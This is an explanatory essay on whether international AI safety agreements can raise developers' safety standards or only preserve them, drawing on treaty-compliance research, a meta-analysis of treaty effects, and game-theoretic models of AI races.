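# Can international agreements raise AI safety standards, or only hold existing ones in place?

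## What it means to raise a safety standard rather than hold it

International agreements on AI safety are arrangements among governments, or between governments and companies, about how developers of advanced AI should limit the dangers of their systems. They range from short declarations to binding treaties, and most of those that deal with the most capable systems date from 2023 or later. Some people think outside pressure can at best stop companies from dropping precautions they already take. Others think an agreement with the right terms can lead companies to take stronger precautions than any of them would choose while rivals are close behind. A government that takes the first view has little reason to make large concessions for an agreement, whereas one that takes the second might let foreign inspectors into its own data centres to get one.

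A recent case shows how easily raising a standard is confused with holding one. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and on his return Trump announced that they would write "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that there were no details on their content, timetable or application. According to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), the president had said a day earlier that guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level, and when asked about the word "minimal", he had replied that the leaders had not gone into definitions. Such guardrails might repeat tests that the largest companies already run, extend those tests to companies that skip them, or require something that no company does today.

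### Who takes part, and through which instruments

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They decide how long to test a model, who sees the results and when to release it. Their home governments can pass laws that bind them and can make binding agreements with other states. Many governments also run an AI safety institute, which tests advanced models and advises on their risks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists such institutes in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, some of which have since changed their names. International bodies such as the UN, the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation) draft texts and bring governments together, but have no direct authority over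 developers.

The instruments differ first in legal force. A declaration states principles and binds nobody. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that more than eighty states and organisations, including the US and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. A year earlier, the US and the UK had declined to join the Paris declaration. The recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had the consensus of its member states, but *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out that it is not legally binding and addresses governments rather than companies. Such texts can still matter later because legislators borrow from them. The EU, for example, took its legal definition of an AI system from the OECD.

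In a voluntary commitment, companies themselves make the promise, as several did at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In September 2026, leading American developers signed an accord with the White House. Under it, they are to set up internal control teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An independent committee that judges their compliance should meet by 31 January 2027. Trump called the accord morally binding, meaning that no court can enforce it.

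A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but its legal force is a poor guide to how much it requires. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, open for signature since September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI. Its risk provisions cover AI systems in general, so the eight jurisdictions in the study that negotiated or signed it did not take on any duty directed at general-purpose models by doing so. A voluntary commitment that companies can drop at any time may therefore require more of a frontier developer than a treaty does.

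Finally, a state or bloc can give its laws effect abroad by setting conditions on access to its market, as the EU does with its AI Act. The Act singles out models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure the computing used to train a model.

Some proposals set a goal before specifying what kind of agreement would achieve it. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to unite around common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. He speaks of a "pact", but few people know what sort of document he means, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico.

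### The basic terms, applied to testing before release

A safety standard is a rule or practice that sets what a developer must or must not do to keep the risk of its AI systems acceptable. For example, a company might test each new model before release to see whether it gives an untrained person real help towards a biological weapon, and hold the model back if it does. This practice is a safety standard whether a statute requires it or the company does it out of habit.

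The baseline is what developers or states would have done without the agreement, which nobody can observe directly. It can differ from present practice within months, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, companies may test less next year because a rival has released early, or more because an accident has frightened them.

Depth is how far an agreement moves behaviour away from the baseline. In their review, Scholefield and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI already report tests for some dangerous capabilities. A treaty that required only such tests would have almost no depth for those four companies if they would have kept testing anyway, but it could have a good deal for a company that tests nothing. Because depth measures only the change in behaviour, an agreement with depth may still reduce the danger only a little. Scholefield and colleagues call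 model testing an immature science and cite the UK institute's own view that tests cannot certify a system as safe.

Compliance is behaviour that matches the terms of the agreement, whether or not the agreement caused it. The four companies would comply with the imaginary treaty on its first day without changing what they do. An agreement can therefore have a high rate of compliance without having affected anyone's behaviour.

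Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. In the testing example, a foreign government would want to know that the published results are real and belong to the model on sale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists three goals for inspectors: confirming that such evaluations are authentic, locating AI computing hardware, and confirming that known hardware is not running a large training job. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons from earlier security agreements, suggests that AI agreements may need on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. Diplomacy has so far produced much less. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree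 on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

Enforcement means the penalties that other parties impose on a party that breaks the agreement, such as sanctions or cuts to its supply of AI chips. It needs to be designed separately from inspection, because inspectors may catch a company that skipped its tests when no government is willing to punish it, and a government ready to impose severe sanctions may never learn of the breach.

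### Holding, spreading and advancing a standard

An agreement can hold a safety standard by stopping developers from abandoning precautions they already take. It can spread a standard by bringing laggards up to the best existing practice. It can also advance a standard by making the best practice itself stricter.

An example with invented figures shows how raising a standard differs from holding it. Company A gives outside experts six weeks to test each new model before release, company B gives them three weeks, and company C gives them no time. Without an agreement, competition would shorten company A's testing period to four weeks and company B's to two within a year.

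| Weeks of outside testing | A | B | C | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| In a year, without an agreement (baseline) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| In a year, if an agreement holds the standard | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| In a year, if an agreement spreads it | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| In a year, if an agreement advances it | 9 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

For each company, depth is the number of weeks under the agreement minus the number in the baseline. The average is one week for the agreement that holds the standard, four for the one that spreads it and two for the one that advances it. The first is easy to dismiss because an observer who compares next year with today sees no change. Spreading the standard doubles today's average number of weeks but leaves company A, the leader in safety practice, where it was. Advancing the standard, in this version, raises only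 A's number. Real agreements can combine these effects. For example, a rule of eight weeks for everyone would raise B and C and also take A beyond its present practice.

Many disputes about AI agreements come from confusing three results: raising the strictest standard, keeping it from weakening, and spreading it to more companies. A summit text that contains nothing beyond what the most careful company already does fails to raise the standard, but critics who call it empty overlook its other possible effects. It may still bind that company to a practice it was about to drop, or bring the practice to a competitor. The number of companies with safety policies can also grow for years while the strictest policy stays the same or gets weaker, so supporters are wrong to cite that growth as proof that standards are rising.

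Which result matters most depends on where the danger lies. If the best existing practice is good enough and the threat comes from a careless developer with a powerful model, spreading that practice to other developers would remove most of the danger. But if the best practice is inadequate, developers who adopt it will still fall short. Much of the disagreement over treaties is about this second possibility.

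### The case against AI safety treaties and the case for them

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the US should talk to other countries about AI safety but accept no formally binding limits. Keegan McBride works at the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer at the R Street Institute, an American think tank. They give three reasons. First, a global text will tend to be vague, because governments readily endorse AI that is "safe" or "fair" but people disagree about what these words require, even within one country. Second, limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear arms, which had a clear aim and concerned components that were rare, costly or hard to move. To monitor AI systems, states would need deep access to models, data and code, and companies had already refused to give the first safety institutes early access. Third,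 they say, states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, so limits would restrain the US, which leads in AI, while its rivals caught up.

The claim that rivals will cheat whenever it benefits them goes further than the view that agreements can only hold standards in place. If the claim is true, a treaty will not hold a standard in their territory either.

Trump has made the competitive part of the argument himself. In September 2026 he said that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by a year or more (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Days later he objected to governing AI jointly with Xi, saying it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). By November he was telling an interviewer that both leaders wanted reasonable safety rules (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Trump says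 he and Xi want moderate AI rules*). He could say this without giving up the argument, since a rule that costs American companies nothing would not reduce their lead.

Supporters of treaties reply that competition is why they are needed. Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, report that researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules partly because AI harms cross borders and the supply chain for AI hardware is global, and partly because competing states may neglect safety. The treaty they propose would require audits of every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and of its developer's security and management. A network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable, a decision that developers now make themselves under voluntary arrangements.

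Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, demand far more in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, so even the most careful developer's practice falls short. They want a coalition led by the US and China to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, both already public in 2025, used four to five times the proposed maximum. They acknowledge that the halt would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that the political will for it does not exist. The idea has some support in Congress, where Representative Yassamin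 Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

The two camps describe the present similarly. McBride and Thierer complain of aspirational principles with no clear route to implementation, while Scholefield and colleagues criticise voluntary commitments and broad principles. They disagree partly about how verification would work, which is a factual question. McBride and Thierer assume that inspectors must see inside models. Scher and colleagues would mostly count and monitor chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones. If that works, the objection about access to code is much weaker, and so is the prediction that limits would bind only the US. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that if an agreement controlled only computing power, AI would still improve through better data and algorithms. Scher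 and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research, which is harder to observe than a data centre.

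## Testing whether an agreement raised a standard

To find out whether an agreement raised a safety standard, an assessor has to record what developers did before it, estimate what they would have done without it, measure what they did afterwards, and rule out other causes of the difference. The second step is by far the hardest. Counting violations without making that estimate is misleading, and political scientists have argued since the 1990s about how misleading it is.

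### How to carry out the test

The record of earlier practice has to be specific enough for someone to repeat the measurement later. For example, it is useful to note that outside experts had six weeks with each of company A's last four models, and that the company delayed one release because of what they found. Noting only that the company tests its models is much less useful.

The record should also begin before serious negotiations do. *Before ratification* describes how a state that expects to gain from a treaty may change its own policies first, to win over groups whose support a partner country needs to ratify. Researchers who measure change only from ratification treat these policies as earlier practice and so underestimate the treaty's effect. AI companies have a similar reason to move early, since a company that has already adopted a mild rule can argue for writing that rule into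 the agreement.

The assessor needs a stand-in for the baseline. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, suggest using either practice at the time the parties signed or a projection of the yearly trend up to then. They admit that both are crude, and the choice between them can determine whether the agreement appears to have raised the standard. Suppose that the average period of outside testing fell by a week a year, from eight weeks to six, before the parties signed an AI agreement, and that it is still six weeks two years later. The agreement had no effect if the baseline is practice at signing, but it added two weeks if the baseline is the trend, which would have cut testing to four weeks by then.

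Researchers can run a stronger test where long records exist. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* applied interrupted time series analysis to cigarette consumption. In this method, researchers fit a trend to the years before an event, extend it past the event and check whether the later figures depart from it. But frontier AI developers are few and have released powerful models for only a few years, so any estimate of a trend in their testing is rough.

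A trend can also stop being relevant. The START treaty between the US and the Soviet Union, concluded at the end of the Cold War, cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent. The cut looks deep compared with earlier Soviet production, but Downs and colleagues point out that those production figures came from a political system that has since disappeared. A serious AI accident or a change of government could likewise make last year's trend a poor guide to what developers would do next year.

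For the later measurement, the assessor has to choose among outputs, outcomes and impacts, which analysts of environmental treaties distinguish (*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*). If the agreement is about testing AI models, a published testing policy is an output, extra weeks for the testers are an outcome, and fewer dangerous models in public use are an impact. Depth is about outcomes rather than impacts. Crossen (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, starts by observing that environmental treaties are numerous and compliance with them is fairly high, yet the global commons keep deteriorating. The unit of measurement also has to stay the same, so that a company that splits one evaluation into five isn't counted as doing more testing.

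Finally, something other than the agreement may have caused the change. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the example of the Paris Commission, a pollution body, which banned oil-based drilling fluids in new North Sea wells. By then industry had developed water-based substitutes, which made the ban much easier to accept and might have displaced the older fluids anyway. Similarly, AI developers might test more because testing has become cheaper, large customers insist on it, or a law at home requires it.

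A comparison with developers outside the agreement helps to separate these causes, but it can still mislead. Companies that join may already have been planning to test more, which makes the agreement look stronger than it is, while companies that stay out may copy the members, which makes it look weaker. Long-run correlations are no more reliable. Chilton and Posner warn that features of human rights data can lead researchers to mistakenly credit treaties with improvements, and they illustrate this by comparing ratifications of the Convention against Torture with an index of state repression from 1950 to 2010. The total number of ratifications almost never falls, so it will correlate with anything else that rises over the same decades.

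### Why a compliance rate can mislead

Two hypothetical agreements show how much the baseline matters. One requires developers to publish a safety policy, which 85 out of 100 would do anyway. The other requires them to give outside testers access before each release, which only 10 out of 100 would do anyway.

| Of 100 developers | Publish a safety policy | Admit outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Would do so without the agreement | 85 | 10 |
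| Do so under the agreement | 90 | 60 |
| Changed their behaviour because of it | 5 | 50 |
| Break the rule | 10 | 40 |

Compliance is 90 per cent for the agreement on safety policies and 60 per cent for the agreement on testers. The agreement on testers has four times as many violators, but it changed the behaviour of ten times as many developers. Even with perfect compliance, the agreement on safety policies could have changed the behaviour of only 15 developers.

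These results depend on the first row. If competition would have cut the number of companies with a published policy from 85 to 60, the first agreement changed the behavior of 30 companies rather than 5. If a domestic law would have made 55 companies admit testers anyway, the second changed the behavior of only 5. Counting companies also treats them all as equally important. If the 40 violators include the three companies with the most capable models, the second agreement may have done little for safety even though 50 companies changed their behavior.

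### The dispute over high compliance

In *On Compliance*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They call this an assumption because they think nobody can verify the overall level of compliance empirically. In their view, when a state falls short, the cause is often unclear treaty wording, a lack of staff or money to carry the treaty out, or a change in economic and social conditions, rather than a calculated decision to cheat. Punishment does little about these causes, so they recommend better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing.

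An AI agreement would certainly have some failures of this kind. For example, a government might promise to test every powerful model on its market but be unable to recruit people who know how, and sanctions would not solve that problem.

Downs and colleagues accept most of this description but reject the lesson that enforcement hardly matters. They argue that governments can choose among many possible treaties and rarely spend years on one that they expect the parties to break. Existing treaties are therefore a biased sample that overrepresents duties governments were more or less willing to carry out anyway. Since a state gains little by cheating on such duties, compliance is high even when nobody threatens punishment. But the compliance record would look the same if demanding treaties needed strong enforcement and governments had avoided them because they were unwilling to provide it.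 High compliance with easy treaties therefore cannot show how states would behave under demanding ones.

They compare this with a school board member who supported budget cuts that reduced her district's orchestra rehearsals. She goes to concerts there and in a rival district that kept its funding, and counts similarly few mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

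A model of a tariff treaty shows why more demanding commitments need more enforcement. Without a treaty, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. To deter cheating, they agree that any violation will bring back high tariffs for a set number of periods. As the promised cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. In the example that Downs and colleagues work through, the threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent. Tariff retaliation alone can protect a cut of at most 37.19 per cent, even if it is permanent, because governments in the model give less weight to losses further in the future. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but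 deeper cuts need more punishment wherever each side can gain by cheating while the other complies.

Some agreements do not depend on enforcement. Downs mentions rules for emergencies at sea, where each party is better off following the common procedure once the others do. A shared format for reporting AI incidents might work the same way. A rule that delays a profitable release by several weeks almost certainly would not, because a company that ignored it would gain an advantage over those that obeyed.

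The history of arms control gives the selection argument some support. In 1972, the first agreement from the SALT talks between the US and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues contrast these agreements with the naval treaty that the major powers signed in Washington after the First World War. They describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced. Two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000. The navies deliberately built these ships too big, so neither unclear wording nor a lack of capacity explains the violations.

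The same paper cites trade as an area where duties and enforcement grew together. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When members agreed to much larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also abolished the veto, so rulings now take effect unless every member rejects them.

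Downs later tried to measure the link between an agreement's depth and its enforcement, using data that he and two colleagues had presented at a conference in 1997. The data covered fifty environmental agreements that were in force and that the US had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or provided only for non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a sanction, a fine, enforcement in domestic courts or something similar. The researchers scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

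That strong correlation could mean that governments attach penalties to demanding treaties, that penalties make treaties work, or both, because the researchers measured depth as the change in behaviour since signing rather than the change the treaty required. This measure, which Downs himself calls "admittedly crude", includes changes that would have happened anyway, and it would count an ambitious agreement that failed as shallow. Downs concedes that governments might demand enforcement and be wrong to think that it helps. He responds that ambitious agreements with weak enforcement, such as a long series of fishing agreements, were often violated. These are isolated cases, as he says, but they support the same conclusion as the naval treaty.

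Downs also doubts that unclear wording and lack of capacity are always innocent. Negotiators sometimes write a vague clause on purpose because they could not agree on a clear one. When a party misses a duty and blames the text, an assessor can check how long the parties have argued over its meaning. They should be able to clarify accidental vagueness quickly once someone raises the problem, but will probably still be arguing years later if the clause covered up a disagreement.

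Chayes and Chayes may well be right about most treaties, and Downs and his colleagues about the few that demand a lot, so the two camps disagree less than they appear to. An AI agreement that repeats what careful companies already do can probably rely on help and dialogue. But governments would learn almost nothing from its compliance record about whether help and dialogue would also be enough to get companies to accept a rule that delayed them by months.

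### Why an agreement might only hold a standard

Two further arguments suggest that agreements tend to preserve existing practice even when the parties sincerely want more.

Many human rights treaties create courts and committees that judge how a government treats its own citizens, and it is not obvious why any government would agree to that. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, Moravcsik studied the regime that European governments built after the Second World War and found that the strongest support for enforceable duties came from newly established democracies. Their leaders feared that a later government might abolish the rights they had just introduced, and an outside court would make that harder. A treaty of this kind locks in a policy that already exists.

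An agreement that locks in an existing standard is harder to test because it may change nothing for years. Suppose a government already requires six weeks of outside testing and signs a treaty with the same rule. An assessor a year later would find the period unchanged and no sign that it would have changed without the treaty. If a new government then wants to cut the period to two weeks but keeps it at six only because of the treaty, the treaty is preserving four weeks of testing. This effect appears only after the change of government, so a single early measurement is not enough for an agreement designed to last.

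Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse argue that lock-in is worthwhile only when the gain from making future policy more certain exceeds the loss of sovereignty. They expect new democracies to gain most, and established democracies and dictatorships to have less reason to join. If this applied to AI, the US and China would be poor candidates for lock-in. It may not apply, because AI policy can change sharply even in an established democracy, and it is disputed whether Moravcsik's finding extends beyond post-war Europe.

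The political scientist Arild Underdal's "law of the least ambitious programme" holds that when an agreement needs every party's consent, it can go only as far as the least willing party will accept. Suppose three governments would accept at most eight, five and two weeks of compulsory testing. A rule that needs all three to agree will require two weeks. That could still increase testing in a country whose companies do none, but it would require nothing more of companies that already test for at least two weeks.

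Consensus does not always produce this result, since the others can pay a reluctant government to accept more, give it lighter duties, or start without it. Downs compared fourteen environmental agreements that began with broad membership, soft duties and near-unanimous voting with seven that began smaller and had much stronger enforcement. The typical agreement among the seven achieved significantly more cooperation, even after the researchers allowed for its size, while nearly a third of the fourteen appeared to have achieved nothing. Membership of the seven also grew by an average of 308 per cent. But seven agreements are too few to be conclusive, and Downs warns that a small start may not work in security, where the states that stay out can be the ones that matter most. An AI agreement without the US or China would face that problem.

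### What a review of 224 studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to find out how well treaties work in general in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated treaties' effects quantitatively, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. According to his co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, only 82 of those studies reported their results in enough detail for the team to combine them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

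The team had published its plan in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. The plan included comparisons by policy field, enforcement, number of countries and study design, so the researchers are less likely to have searched for striking patterns after seeing the data.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no measurable effect in the intended direction. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which researchers had associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face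 few consequences when they ignore them. GATT, a trade treaty, was associated with less child labour.

The team then compared the design features of treaties in the five fields where it had found no general effect. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results, while complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules were not. Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also tended to do better. Poirier and Hoffman suggest, much as Underdal does, that negotiators who need a consensus may weaken the text as more countries with different positions join.

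These findings favour Downs over Chayes and Chayes, whose remedies rely heavily on openness and dialogue. Trade treaties succeeded even without enforcement mechanisms, but this may not count against Downs, because he defines enforcement more broadly than Poirier does. Poirier means a specific penalty that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. Downs also counts unwritten threats. In trade, any government can answer a broken promise by raising its own tariffs, so a treaty with no enforcement clause may still have strong enforcement in his sense.

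Surprisingly, effects were largest when researchers measured them from the signing of a treaty. They were much smaller when measured from ratification and absent when measured from entry into force, according to Democracy Without Borders. If treaties worked mainly through legal obligation, one would expect effects to appear once the treaty bound its parties. Hoffman and his colleagues infer that successful treaties work mainly through socialisation, meaning that governments adopt new expectations of one another while they negotiate, often with campaigners and the press watching.

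Timing alone cannot show whether an agreement raised a standard. Governments may sign when they are already about to change a policy for their own reasons, as the selection argument predicts. They may also act before ratification to encourage a partner, as *Before ratification* describes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need evidence of what officials intended before the talks and whether the talks changed their minds.

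The 53 pooled treaties may not represent the more than 250,000 that exist, because they are the ones for which somebody had usable data. An average effect near zero can also hide treaties that helped and treaties that did harm, and the lack of a measurable effect does not prove that there was none.

The team compared outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour by converting each result to a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. This creates a more technical problem, because a Z-statistic grows with the amount of data as well as with the size of the effect. Economists have yearly trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries, and that alone could make trade treaties look more effective than treaties on subjects with sparse records.

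The finding on enforcement is also uncertain because governments choose which treaties carry penalties. If they add penalties mainly to treaties they already mean to keep, those treaties would do better even if the penalties had no effect. The review therefore gives good reason to doubt that an AI treaty without enforcement would achieve much, but much weaker reason to expect that adding a sanctions clause would make it effective. Inspection could still be useful despite the result on transparency, because governments have to find a violation before they can punish it.

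### How a fixed limit loses force

A standard can also weaken while its text stays the same and everyone complies. Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training runs. If better algorithms triple what a given amount of computation can achieve each year, then after two years a training run at the ceiling could achieve what would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began.

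| Years since the agreement | Amount at the start that 10^24 FLOP now matches | Limit that would be as strict as the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

By the end of the second year, a developer that obeys the limit can build a model as capable as one that would have broken the limit at the start. An assessor would miss this by looking only at depth, which is how far the limit falls below what developers would otherwise use. Suppose that without the agreement, the compute used in the largest training run would have started at 10^26 FLOP and quadrupled each year. The gap between that baseline and the limit of 10^24 FLOP would grow from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1,600 in two years. Measured in FLOP, the agreement would have become deeper,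 even though it allowed more capable models than before. An assessor therefore has to ask both how far the limit holds developers back and what it still lets them build.

The rate of threefold a year is an assumption, and the research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose might slow it. If the rate continued, their limit would have to fall below 10^22 FLOP in the fifth year to stay as strict as it was at the start. They would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors would by then also have to watch many smaller runs.

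## Finding what keeps a standard low in a race

In a race, being first or ahead is worth so much that each side has a reason to cut safety work to go faster. In the tariff treaty that Downs and colleagues modelled, each side could gain by cheating while the other complied, so a more demanding treaty needed a longer punishment. Whether AI developers are in that position depends partly on how much a developer expects to lose if a system it rushed causes a disaster. If a developer gains by cheating whatever its rivals do, an agreement needs penalties or rewards to raise a standard. If each developer would rather be careful as long as its rivals are, reliable information about the rivals may be enough.

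### The same choice with and without a shared danger

Suppose developers A and B each choose between a strict safety standard and a lax one. The table shows A's payoffs, and B's mirror them.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff in a plain race | A's payoff with a shared accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 3 | 3 |
| Lax | Strict | 4 | 2 |
| Strict | Lax | 0 | 0 |
| Lax | Lax | 1 | 1 |

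In the plain race, A does better by being lax whatever B does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B is strict, and 1 rather than 0 if B is lax. B reasons the same way, so both are lax and get 1, although both would get 3 if they were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An inspector who only reports what B is doing cannot solve it, because A gains a point by being lax even when it knows that B is strict. An agreement has to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than one point for a lax developer.

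In the last column, an accident at one lax developer would hurt both, which lowers the payoff of a lone lax developer from 4 to 2. A now prefers to make the same choice as B. The game has two equilibria, one where both developers are strict and one where both are lax, and in each, neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone. In this second game, called an assurance game, each developer's suspicion that the other will be lax is enough to keep both lax. An agreement can raise the standard without punishing anyone if it convinces each developer that the other will be strict.

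How sure each developer must be that the other will be strict depends on the payoffs. With these numbers, A should be strict if it thinks B is more likely than not to be strict. If a lone lax developer got 2.9 instead of 2, A would have to be about 91 per cent sure, and inspections would have to be much more reliable.

An accident would also hurt a strict developer whose rival is lax. Suppose each developer loses two points from this risk whenever at least one of them is lax. The last two payoffs then fall to −2 and −1. A's choice stays the same, because once B is lax, A loses the two points either way. But if two lax developers create twice as much risk as one, the last payoff falls to −3, and A should be strict whatever B does. A therefore has to consider both how large the danger is and whether its own restraint would reduce it.

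### The first model of an AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice* in 2016. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits it as the first formal model of how competition reduces safety in AI development, and most later models build on it or respond to it. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each team chooses once, on a continuous scale, how careful to be. Care makes a disaster less likely but slows the team down, and the team that finishes first determines how safe the outcome is.

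More teams can raise the risk because each extra rival makes a careful team less likely to win. Suppose each rival has an 80 per cent chance of being so far behind that a careful team would still beat it. With one rival, the careful team wins 80 per cent of the time. With five, it wins only about a third of the time, because all five have to be far behind at once. A team that would probably lose the race by being careful has less reason to avoid cutting corners.

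More surprisingly, knowledge of rivals' progress can also raise the risk. A team that knows nothing about its rivals' progress has to pick one level of care for every situation it might be in. But two teams that know they are tied also know that a small cut in safety work could decide the race, so each has a reason to cut a little more than the other. Knowledge can also lower the risk, because a team that learns it is far ahead can take more care, but in the 2016 model the harmful effect can be larger.

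The teams in the model choose only once. They can use what they know about each other to decide how many corners to cut, but they cannot slow down because a rival has slowed down, or speed up to punish one that broke a promise. An agreement relies on such responses, so the model gives only a weak argument against inspecting AI developers, even though inspectors would tell each side where the other stands.

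### Pacing when rivals can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University, models two competing firms that can respond to each other by changing their speed of development at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Once one firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger grows or stays the same as the leading firm gets further above the threshold.

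Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level with each other at the threshold advance with it at speed *g*. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader pauses at some point, as long as safety is not too far behind.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as the firm advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival advances, with α larger than β. If both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − *g*)α. These two losses mark the boundaries between the model's three outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh compare them with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing rate.

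With α = 2 and β = 1, values that they use for illustration, the boundaries are as follows.

| Outcome | Effective hazard if *g* = 0.5 | Effective hazard if *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not | below 0.5 | below 0.1 |
| Both are equilibria | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not | above 1 | above 0.2 |

The middle row is the assurance game again. In that range, two firms that are level on the threshold both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In a worked example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if the rival then keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This small difference is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race if it expects its rival to race.

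The table also shows that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If the disaster rate is a constant 0.3 whenever a firm is above the threshold, firms race when *g* is 0.5, but constant racing is no longer an equilibrium when *g* is 0.9. Governments could therefore discourage constant racing by speeding up safety research, without restricting any developer. But when the danger rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at some hazard levels even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

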